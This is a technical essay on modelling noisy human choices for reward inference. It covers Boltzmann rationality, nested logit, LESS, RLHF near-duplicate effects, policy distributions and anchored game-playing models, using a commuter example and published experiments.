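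Such estimates can be misleading, as the models that combine two theories show. Without the contextual correction, expected utility accounts for 14% of choices under normal noise and 85% under the Boltzmann rule. Both fits attribute about 85% of choices to a risk-averse type and 15% to a risk-seeking type, and they differ mainly in which of the two types expected utility describes.

### From gambles to skilled tasks

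Demonstrations, like gambles, involve dominated options, and most of the things a driver could do are dominated. The commuter could circle a car park on the way home, or turn round and drive the same street twice. At β = 1, with a point for each minute saved, the Boltzmann rule predicts that a commuter choosing between a route and the same route with a pointless ten-second loop would add the loop 46% of the time. This is as implausible as the rule's prediction for the £24 gamble. Under random preference, someone who always dislikes delay never adds the loop. One recorded loop would therefore permanently rule out a constant dislike of delay, as it would for the perfect chooser, unless the model adds a small tremble.

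However, people can usually see that one gamble dominates another, because both are on the screen. The commuter cannot see the traffic on route A from route B. If B is slower this month and no better in any other way, the commuter may still take it without realizing it is worse. The rarity of dominated choices among gambles is therefore some evidence about pointless loops but very little about hidden delays.

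The error rates don't transfer either. Participants in these experiments answered unfamiliar questions, and their tremble rates fell sharply within a single session, so an experienced driver probably trembles less at each decision. But a long driving demonstration contains many decisions, so even rare trembles add up. Skilled tasks also involve physical errors, such as braking too late, that have no counterpart when someone clicks on one of two gambles.

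In a task with several steps, a random preference model must also assume how long a taste lasts. A commuter who wants a quiet road tonight probably wants it for the whole drive. If the model draws a new taste at every junction, it will predict drives that start towards the quiet road and then switch to the fast one. The gamble experiments cannot show how long tastes last, because each question is a separate task.

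The method of asking twice does carry over to demonstrations. An experimenter can record the same person doing the same task several times from the same starting point and estimate the noise from how much the demonstrations vary, without knowing the reward or assuming a theory of value. This method can't detect errors that the person makes every time, and differences between recordings could also arise because the person learned something or wanted variety.

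## Options that resemble one another

People rarely do the same task in exactly the same way twice. A commuter may take route B in the left lane on Monday and in the right lane on Tuesday, and the analyst has to decide whether these are two options or one. Under the Boltzmann rule, this decision can greatly change the prediction, because each added option lowers the probability of all the others.

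People now usually explain Debreu's objection to IIA with buses. Suppose a traveller likes the car and the bus equally and takes each half the time. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire divides the buses into red and blue. The Boltzmann rule then gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car falls from 50% to 33%. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to 10%. But the traveller doesn't care about the colour of a bus, so the sensible prediction with two colours is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. IIA rules this out because it requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely after the blue bus is added.

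### Counting trajectories

Near-copies are harder to spot among trajectories than in the example of the red and blue buses, and there are far more of them. Suppose a commuter chooses between route A, which has one lane, and route B, which has two, and doesn't care which lane they use. If the analyst records the lane once per drive, B counts as two trajectories, and at β = 1 the predicted probability of taking A falls from 73% to 58%. If the analyst records the lane every minute for ten minutes, B counts as 1,024 trajectories and the probability of A falls to 0.3%, even though the commuter's preferences are the same.

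When trajectories form a continuum, the sum in the Boltzmann formula becomes an integral, and its value depends on the coordinates. The same set of robot-arm movements can have different probabilities depending on whether the analyst describes them by the arm's joint angles or by the position of its hand. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that near-copies are also unevenly spread. A path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few neighbours, while a path across open floor has many, so the rule gives open floor more probability for reasons unrelated to reward.

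Modelling one turn at a time helps if all the near-copies come after the same turn, as the twenty routes in the earlier example do. But actions can have near-copies too, since a driver can move the steering wheel to any angle.

### Choosing a group first

Economists often use nested logit to fix this. The analyst sorts the options into groups of similar ones, called nests. The person picks a group and then a member of it. Within group k, the choice follows the Boltzmann rule with its own rationality parameter:

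$$P(i \mid k) = \frac{\exp(\beta_k v_i)}{\sum_{j \in k}\exp(\beta_k v_j)}$$

The choice between groups also follows the Boltzmann rule, with parameter μ, and the value of a group is the same log-sum that Pitis uses for the value of a menu:

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(\mu V_k)}{\sum_l \exp(\mu V_l)}, \qquad V_k = \frac{1}{\beta_k}\log\sum_{j \in k}\exp(\beta_k v_j)$$

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* explains that the ratio μ/β_k lies between 0 and 1 and that the analyst has to estimate it from data. If every ratio is 1, the model is the plain Boltzmann rule. As a group's ratio approaches 0, the group's value approaches that of its best member, so near-copies add almost nothing. In the bus example, the car's probability is 33% at a ratio of 1, 41% at 0.5 and almost 50% near 0.

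Nested logit is still a random utility model. According to TFResource's *Nested Logit Model*, the random disturbance has one part shared by the whole group and another specific to each option. A traveller who doesn't want to take the bus one day therefore avoids buses of both colours. IIA still holds between options in the same group, but not between options in different groups.

Shared noise also makes the pointless ten-second loop from the earlier driving example less likely. If the drives with and without the loop form a group with β_k = 20, the loop's probability within the group falls from 46% to 3%.

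Grouping is limited because each option must belong to exactly one group, while a route may share its first half with one route and its second half with another. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes a version for road networks in which the driver chooses one road segment at a time and the amount of noise varies from place to place. The network then determines the grouping, and this version often fits route choices better than one with constant noise.

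### Dividing by similarity

Bobu and colleagues do without groups. Their model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), describes each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. It then divides the trajectory's Boltzmann weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi,\xi')\,d\xi'}, \qquad s(\xi,\xi') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

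R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. The similarity s is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features diverge, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. If twenty trajectories have identical features and no other trajectory is similar to them, each keeps a twentieth of its weight, and together they count as one option.

To compare the three rules, suppose route B splits around a small park into B1 and B2, both worth 9. The features are travel time in minutes and distance from the river in kilometres. B1 and B2 take the same time and differ by 0.1 km in distance from the river, while A is a minute faster and differs from them by 3 km. With σ = 0.2, the similarity of B1 and B2 is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, and A has almost no similarity to either. LESS therefore divides the weights of B1 and B2 by 1.88 and leaves A's weight unchanged. For nested logit, B1 and B2 form a group with β_k =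 4, and μ is 1. We ignore route C because it is so improbable.

| Rule | Route A (10) | Route B1 (9) | Route B2 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Nested logit | 69.6% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| LESS, β = 1 | 71.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

LESS and nested logit both keep the probability of choosing A close to the 73.1% it was before the split, but they give different odds within the group. If roadworks make B2 one point worse, the odds of B1 against B2 become 2.7 to 1 under LESS and 55 to 1 under nested logit. Nested logit suits a commuter whose liking for that side of town varies from day to day, because that variation affects B1 and B2 equally. LESS suits a commuter who misjudges each travel time separately.

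LESS also counts neighbours that are almost never chosen, so adding one can raise the probability of a different option. Suppose A and B are equally good and the commuter is careful, with β = 20. Adding a version of B that is 12 seconds slower and 0.1 km away raises A's probability from 50% to 60%, although the commuter takes the new version less than 1% of the time. Nested logit, like any random utility model, rules this out. Adding an option had a similar effect in Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment, but there the new option gave people a reason to gather more information, which a slower copy of B does not give the commuter.

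### Tests of LESS

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether LESS predicts people's choices. They recruited 80 people online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and dropped three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were just as short. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from LESS's.

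This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the groups had only 40 and 37 people and the significance test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 against the Boltzmann rule. The study also doesn't test the similarity formula, because the researchers simply counted the three right-hand paths as copies of one another. Nested logit with a ratio of 0.26 would fit the 41% exactly, but it has a free parameter to adjust.

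Next they ran simulations in which they knew the true reward. A simulated person showed a robot how close to stay to each of two objects on the way to a goal. The researchers used eight rewards and generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with LESS and 1,200 with the Boltzmann rule. They then inferred the reward from every set under both models. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated, giving the true reward more probability and ranking it first more often. We would expect this of any two models, since Bayesian inference works best with the correct likelihood. The simulations show that the choice of model matters, but human data are needed to decide which one to use.

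The last experiment used real demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Analysts cannot add up every trajectory the arm could follow, so they use a random sample, and different samples can lead to different inferred rewards. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the results differed.

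With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. The trend was similar for the table task but not for the body task. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule gave more consistent results for the smallest samples. These results don't show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the true reward and a method can reach the same wrong answer every time.

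### When the two rules infer different rewards

Bobu and colleagues explain these results by arguing that an observer using the Boltzmann rule learns too much from demonstrations with few neighbours and too little from those with many. The intuitive reason is that the rule assigns a low probability to an isolated trajectory, and an improbable event should change an observer's mind more. Rohin Shah found the claim plausible but showed that this reason doesn't support it. How far a Bayesian observer updates depends on how much more probable the demonstration is under one reward than under another, and it can be improbable under both.

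Shah simplifies the problem by sorting trajectories into clusters with identical features. Under both rules, the person in effect picks a cluster c and then a random member of it. At β = 1, the odds between two candidate rewards R₁ and R₂ after the observer sees a choice from c are

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid c)}{P(R_2 \mid c)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{\exp(R_1(c))}{\exp(R_2(c))} \times \frac{\sum_{c'} n_{c'} \exp(R_2(c'))}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'} \exp(R_1(c'))}$$

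Here n is the number of trajectories in a cluster under the Boltzmann rule, and 1 for every cluster under LESS. The size of the chosen cluster cancels out except in the two sums, so the rules differ only in the last fraction.

Suppose route B comes in twenty equivalent versions and A in one. The observer compares "saves time" (10, 9, 0) with "slightly prefers B" (9, 10, 0). Seeing the commuter take A one evening multiplies the odds of "saves time" by 2.7 under LESS and by 6.6 under the Boltzmann rule. Seeing the commuter take B multiplies the odds of "slightly prefers B" by 2.7 under LESS but only 1.1 under the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues describe this pattern.

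This claim doesn't always hold. Suppose the second candidate is instead a commuter who loves the scenery on route C and hates route B, with rewards of (9, 0, 10). An evening on A still favours "saves time" by 2.7 to 1 under LESS. Under the Boltzmann rule it favours the scenery lover by 2.2 to 1, because someone who wants to save time would most likely be on one of the twenty versions of B. Inference under the Boltzmann rule can therefore also lead to the opposite conclusion from LESS after an isolated demonstration. Shah concludes that the claim probably holds in typical cases but isn't guaranteed to.

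All this takes LESS as the standard, which makes sense only if its measure of similarity matches the person's. The analyst has to know which features people notice, including those that don't affect the reward. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who also judged similarity by a path's average position, a feature the robot didn't know about. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann rule did. However, they acknowledge that a person would behave much like a Boltzmann chooser if a hidden feature made every option look different to them.

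The features also need sensible units. In the example above, measuring the distance from the river in metres would put B1 and B2 a hundred units apart, so LESS would no longer treat them as similar. The bandwidth also affects which trajectories count as similar. LESS gives the same answer as the Boltzmann rule, 57.6% for route A, if the bandwidth is so small that no two distinct trajectories count as similar or so large that all of them do. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best describes how the sampled trajectories are spread out in feature space. This is convenient, but it uses no information about what people regard as similar.

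### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly coloured packet of peanuts without noticing a bigger, cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper prefers bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

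They tested the effects of such errors in four simulated grids that contained lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from their own set of options, and the robot used the Boltzmann rule to infer the reward, assuming the person had chosen from a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one. It can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes leads to a better guess.

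| Robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the person would choose the same demonstration from either set and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. Under these conditions, swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two results mirror each other.

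The last row is much worse because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The person's best available demonstration can be the worst one in the robot's set. The robot then assumes the person rejected many better options, so it infers roughly the opposite of what they want. In one example, someone who could only choose between two long paths through lava took the slightly less bad one, and the robot inferred that they liked both lava and long paths.

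Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This advice conflicts with the example of the red and blue buses, because a larger set usually contains more near-copies, and each one changes the inference under the Boltzmann rule. Their own sets included only demonstrations that were optimal for some reward, which excluded most near-copies. The advice is safer with a rule that corrects for similarity.

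### Rewards learned from comparisons of text

Many texts differ only in wording, much as a red bus and a blue bus differ only in colour. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots. Annotators pick their favourite among several responses to a prompt. A reward model learns to score responses by fitting the Boltzmann rule to these choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce responses with high scores.

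*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how near-duplicate responses can lead a Boltzmann model to score the less popular answer higher. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about the wording. If annotators see one response of each kind, a model fitted to their choices scores the popular kind higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. If they see two versions of the popular answer and one of the other, they choose each popular version 30% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time. The model then scores the less popular answer higher than either version by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

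In their model, a chatbot generates all n responses in each query, and a fraction z of its responses are of the popular kind. With enough data, training makes the chatbot abandon the popular answer if the share of people who prefer it is below

$$F = \frac{z - z^n}{1 - z^n - (1-z)^n}$$

when n is at least three. F is the average share of popular responses in queries that contain both kinds. With four responses and z = 0.8, it is 0.66, so an answer that 60% of people prefer loses. The incentive is perverse because the more often the chatbot already gives the popular answer, the more support that answer needs to survive.

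Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, choosing an informative answer about 70% of the time regardless of how many were offered. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. A reward model trained on 800 queries, each with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, did worse than chance. The annotators were simulated and the published results cover only one prompt, but the failure follows from how the choices were split. The three informative answers shared 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the short answer got 30%.

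Standard RLHF uses pairs of responses and mostly avoids the problem. Some other methods, such as inclusive learning, don't. Inclusive learning treats the logarithm of the chatbot's probability for a response as its reward. If the popular answer has 10 wordings and the other answer has 100, the chatbot gives the popular answer only 13% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, which have more possible wordings.

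*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulations. RLHF nearly always produced the majority's choice when there were two options, but switched to the minority's choice when a third option was added. In that paper, IIA is a condition on how a method combines many people's preferences, not Luce's condition on the odds of each choice.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) drop IIA by using normal noise that can be correlated between options. Someone who likes one option more than average then tends to like similar ones more too. They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations. If a car, a red bus and a blue bus are equally popular, people split evenly between any two of them whether or not the buses are copies. Asking people to pick the best of three does reveal the correlations,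 because the car gets close to half the choices if the buses are copies and a third if the noise is independent and equally large for all three.

The practical gains have been small so far. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted which of two items a person would prefer from how that person ranked four others. On a set of sushi rankings, the correlated model was right 68% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices, compared with 66% for the Boltzmann rule. On film ratings and jokes, the two were within a percentage point. The correlated model did worse than the Boltzmann rule when trained on pairs.

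Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose two kinds of sushi for a menu. The Boltzmann rule picked two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The correlated model picked tuna and sea urchin, because people who don't care for tuna are more likely to enjoy sea urchin. However, these correlations describe differences between people and cannot show which options a single person treats as alike. Pitis suggests using nested logit to group similar responses in RLHF, but in 2026 knew of no one who had developed the idea.

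## People who repeat the same mistake

Some commuters take a slower route than necessary every working day. Larcom, Rauch and Willems found in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* that a significant fraction of commuters on the London Underground were not on their best route. A strike forced many of them to try other routes, and the changes in behaviour lasted. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, so poor information was probably part of the problem. The Boltzmann rule and the mixture model both handle such consistent errors badly.

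### Choices without a memory

Suppose the commuter takes route B four evenings in a row, and the observer already knows that the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0. Most people would expect B again on the fifth evening. But the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 still gives B a probability of 26.9%, and the mixture with ε = 0.40 still gives it 13.4%, because both rules assume that choices are independent once the reward and the situation are fixed. The Boltzmann rule gives four evenings in a row on B a probability of about 0.5%, and treats such a run as chance, with no bearing on the next evening.

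*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the prediction of the next action also depends only on the current situation when the person chooses among whole trajectories. The observer divides the probability of everything up to and including that action by the probability of everything before it, and the earlier choices cancel out.

If the observer doesn't know the reward, past choices affect the prediction only by making B look more valuable, as with the imagined roadworks.

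An analyst can add some memory to the model by hand, as the study of language models did with its bonus for repeating the previous action. But because that bonus depends only on the previous action, it can't account for a driver who always takes the wrong exit at one roundabout, since the driver makes many other turns between visits.

### Choosing a policy instead of a route

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann formula to policies. In their model, the person in effect picks a complete way of behaving and sticks to it, and better policies are more probable:

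$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected return, the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. It serves as a prior, and each observed action updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi \mid \text{past}) \propto P(\pi) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where a_t is the action taken in situation s_t. The prediction for the next action is the average of what the remaining policies would do, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

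The formula also needs a base measure, which sets how much weight each policy has before the reward is taken into account. For each situation, Laidlaw and Dragan use a separate Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its concentration parameter α controls how consistent people are in the model. At α = 1, every set of action probabilities has the same weight. Lower values give more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation.

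For the commuter, we can leave out route C and count only the reward of a single drive. A policy is then the probability of taking B. The table shows the predicted probability of B on the next evening, with β = 1.

| Evenings on B so far | Boltzmann rule | Policy distribution, α = 1 | Policy distribution, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 42% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 79% |
| 4 | 27% | 81% | 95% |

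As α approaches zero, the commuter uses the Boltzmann rule once to choose a route and then takes that route every evening, so observing one evening is enough to learn the choice.

The same β can describe a much more careful person in this model than under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, which weighs the one-point loss separately each evening. Over a hundred drives, a firm habit of taking B loses 100 points. If J counts that total without discounting, then at β = 1 and α = 0.2 the habit starts out so improbable that even after four evenings on B, the predicted probability of B is only about 4%.

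### Computing the distribution

A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation, so the space of policies is very large. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, z, and outputs action probabilities. Each z corresponds to one policy, so drawing a new z is like meeting a new person. For the cooking game described below, z contains 1,000 numbers.

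They train the network to produce policies that earn a high return but differ from one another as much as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big] + H(q_\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's settings, q_θ is the distribution of policies it produces and H is entropy. Reinforcement learning takes care of the first term. The entropy is too hard to calculate directly, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn at random from the base measure. It does this from sequences of ten situations and actions.

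A perfectly trained discriminator gives each policy a score equal to log(q_θ/base), the logarithm of how much more often the first network produces it than the base measure does. The average score measures how far apart the two distributions are, and subtracting it from the return has the same effect as adding the entropy. Laidlaw and Dragan found that training the two networks against each other could be unstable.

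To make predictions, an observer has to work out which values of z fit the person's behaviour so far. Laidlaw and Dragan first approximated the posterior by a separate bell curve for each number in z. This was slow and could not represent a person who was probably one of two quite different types. Their second method avoids z altogether. They sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the next action from everything that came before. None of this requires human data, but it does require knowing the reward.

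### An apple tree and a shared kitchen

The first test used simulated people who walked back and forth around an obstacle, carrying apples to a basket. Each had a usual way round on the outward trip and another on the return, and followed them between 50% and 100% of the time. As expected, the policy distribution predicted the most consistent walkers especially well. It also beat the Boltzmann rule on walkers who picked a direction at random every time, because even they never turned back halfway. The policy distribution learned this, while the Boltzmann rule kept assigning some probability to turning back.

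The more important test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players work together in a kitchen to make and deliver soup. Micah Carroll and colleagues had recorded pairs playing for about three minutes at a time. Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchen layouts and predicted each action from the player's earlier ones. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the negative average log-likelihood per action, so lower scores are better.

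An optimal policy and a Boltzmann-rational one both predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution, using the transformer, did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions. The cloned model had learned from a separate set of human games, while the policy distribution had only the current game to learn from.

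### Pauses and the choice of β

Most of the players' recorded actions were "stay" actions, in which the player does nothing. A three-minute game has about 1,200 time steps, so each lasts around 0.15 seconds. Someone who hesitates for half a second therefore produces three pauses in a row. A player who wants to deliver soup quickly has little reason to pause, so the Boltzmann rule has trouble explaining these pauses.

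To check how much this mattered, Laidlaw and Dragan removed the pauses from both the data and the predictions. The Boltzmann rule then predicted people better than before, though still worse than the policy distribution or behaviour cloning. They also tested a version of their method that used no information about the reward and learned only from the current game. It did about as well as the full model when pauses were included, because it had learned to predict them, but did poorly when they were removed. The comparison without pauses is therefore more informative, and it still favours the policy distribution over the Boltzmann rule. Information about the reward improves predictions, and so does a good prior, since behaviour cloning that started from scratch and learned only during the current game generally did worse.

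The treatment of β was less fair to the Boltzmann rule. Laidlaw and Dragan set 1/β to 0.1 for both models, because this was the noisiest setting at which the simulated players still earned a reasonable return. The PyPI page for their code, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, shows that they trained the Boltzmann player by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of the same size. They did not fit β to people, so the "no better than chance" result applies to one setting of the Boltzmann rule. Since β = 0 is random guessing, a β fitted to human games should do at least about as well as random guessing on similar games. A small tremble towards "stay" would probably have helped too.

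Fitting β would probably not have closed the gap, because the rule is memoryless at every value of β. In simulations of biased people, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved reward inference over assuming β = 1, but could not always capture a systematic bias. For some biases, the best β also varied between rewards, so a value fitted on one task might not suit the next.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cook with each kind of simulated person, then paired them with a stand-in for a human that was trained to imitate recorded games. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann rule in all three kitchens. Giving these partners a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, although adapting to individual habits is the main point of the model. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory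 were harder to train.

### Habits as evidence about rewards

Observers in all of these experiments knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot infer the right reward from behaviour alone, so a better predictor should also be better at inferring rewards. They left testing this to future work.

The commuter example suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose the observer compares "saves time" with "slightly prefers B", which swaps the values of A and B. Under the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, four evenings on B favour the second by 55 to 1. Under the policy distribution with α = 0.2, the odds are only 2.5 to 1, and with these settings they never exceed 2.7 to 1, however many evenings follow. The model treats a habit as roughly one decision, so repeating it adds almost no evidence. This protects the observer from mistaking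 a stubborn habit for a firm preference, but also makes the observer slow to recognise a commuter who really prefers B. To learn more, the observer would have to see what the commuter does in other situations.

Later work has done little to settle the question. Lerner, who proposed a separate β for each situation, planned to compare that model with the Boltzmann rule and the policy distribution on the Overcooked data, but did not get the experiments to run successfully. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that this line of work assumes a policy that stays fixed over time. That assumption is reasonable for a three-minute game of Overcooked, but it would fail for the Underground commuters, whose habits changed after the strike.

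### Starting from recorded habits

If records of human behaviour are available, the analyst can put the habits into the model directly. Let τ be a reference policy, or anchor, that gives the probability of each action according to those records. The person then chooses option i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\tau_i \exp(\beta v_i)}{\sum_j \tau_j \exp(\beta v_j)}$$

Ortega and Braun derived this formula from a penalty on thinking, but here recorded behaviour replaces the starting probabilities. Raising β from zero now moves the model from pure imitation towards perfect choice. If the records show B on 70% of evenings and A on 30%, the model gives A a probability of 30% at β = 0, 54% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 3.

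There is some evidence that people choose like this. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports that in three tasks, people leaned towards the actions they took most often overall, and simplified their behaviour further under time pressure. In this theory, the anchor is a single set of frequencies for all situations, because a policy that depends less on the situation takes less information to represent. For example, a driver who turns right at most junctions will lean towards turning right at any given junction. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* applies the same formula to mice, fitting β to their choices.

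In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who learned from rewards. A model combining a fast process based on working memory with a slower, habit-like one explained their learning best. This supports the idea that habits matter but doesn't test the formula.

Anchoring makes rewards hard to infer, because a habit and a difference in value can produce exactly the same behaviour. The log odds of choosing A over B are log(τ_A/τ_B) + β(v_A − v_B), where τ is the anchor's probability for each option, v is the option's value and β is the weight on value. If the analyst estimates the anchor from the same choices the model is meant to explain, β = 0 fits them perfectly and the reward drops out of the model. The analyst therefore has to estimate the anchor from other people, other tasks or an earlier period.

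### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

The largest tests of anchored choice come from games, where the reward is winning and millions of moves have been recorded. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with networks that imitate human players. These networks predict moves well but play worse than the stronger players they copy. The paper therefore adds a search that simulates continuations and favours moves that either lead to good positions or look human. A constant c sets how much looking human counts. The table shows how often each model's top choice was the move the person made.

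| Players | Imitation only | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in accuracy are small, and for the weakest chess players they barely exceed the margin of error, but a mix of imitation and search always predicted best. Stronger chess players were best predicted with a weaker anchor, perhaps because they plan further ahead. The combined models also played much better. Some won more than 90% of their games against the imitation network and still predicted people more accurately than it did.

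These results support anchoring in general more than they support the exact exponential rule. The search approximately maximises value minus a penalty for departing from human play, but it measures that departure in the opposite direction from the one that gives the rule. Jacob and colleagues say the difference mattered little in practice.

They did use the exponential form for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. The version they studied forbids players to send messages. With a strong anchor, the model predicted people as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against imitation players. With a much weaker anchor, the model predicted people about 6% better than a search with no anchor and scored about 5% higher. Unlike in chess and Go, anchoring did not clearly improve on the predictions of imitation alone.

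None of these comparisons includes a plain Boltzmann rule with a fitted β. The search without an anchor is closer to a perfect chooser. We therefore know that using human records improves on pure optimisation, but not how much of that improvement well-calibrated noise would have achieved.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these approaches in a game based on Minecraft, where players build houses out of blocks. Five people played 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced human assistant. The players could see a transparent blueprint of the house, so the researchers knew the goal. The table shows the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's action in the solo games, calculated from the cross-entropy. It also shows how much of a house each model built on its own.

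| Model of the person | Average probability | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero (near-optimal search) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15.1% | 41% | 71% |
| Search anchored to imitation | 13.8% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

Imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up and it builds too slowly. The anchored model is slightly less accurate but builds almost as fast as a person. Strengthening the anchor raised the average probability to 14.8% but cut the share built after ten minutes to 65%.

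The Boltzmann model's figure is suspiciously bad. A uniform guess over the game's more than 20,000 possible actions would give each one about ten times the probability this figure implies. As in Overcooked, the researchers fixed the noise in advance, this time with an entropy bonus of 0.03, and a noisier Boltzmann player would have predicted people better. The comparison also leaves out the Boltzmann policy distribution, so we can't tell whether a prior over policies could predict people as well as imitation does here.

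The study provides direct evidence against independent choices. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the person's previous action from the imitation model's input, the average probability fell from 15.1% to 9.1%. Removing the model's longer memory instead lowered it to 11.9%. Some of this effect is probably momentum, since a player walking across the site tends to keep walking. The longer memory may also help the model recognise how skilled a player is.

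They then trained assistants to help each simulated person without seeing the blueprint. The assistants had to infer the goal from the person's actions, so this is a partial test of reward inference. Across all the simulated people, assistants trained with anchored models generally helped most, and those trained with the Boltzmann and AlphaZero models helped least. An assistant trained with an anchored model also significantly reduced the number of building actions that 16 real participants needed. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. They did not try assistants trained with the other models of people, so the ranking of those models rests on simulations.

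## Short-sightedness, risk attitudes and false beliefs

A model of habits can predict that the commuter will take route B again without explaining the choice. The commuter might give too little thought to time lost later in the drive, might avoid route A because of its occasional traffic jams, or might wrongly believe that it has roadworks. The explanation matters when something changes. For example, a traffic report would correct the false belief but not the short-sightedness. Analysts can give each bias its own parameter and try to estimate these parameters from behaviour.

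### One equation, eight biases

Most of these models modify the Bellman equation, the standard formula in reinforcement learning for the value of a situation s:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here P is the probability that action a leads to the next situation s′, and r is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum is the action's Q-value, and the maximum means the person takes the best action now and at every later step. Since V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

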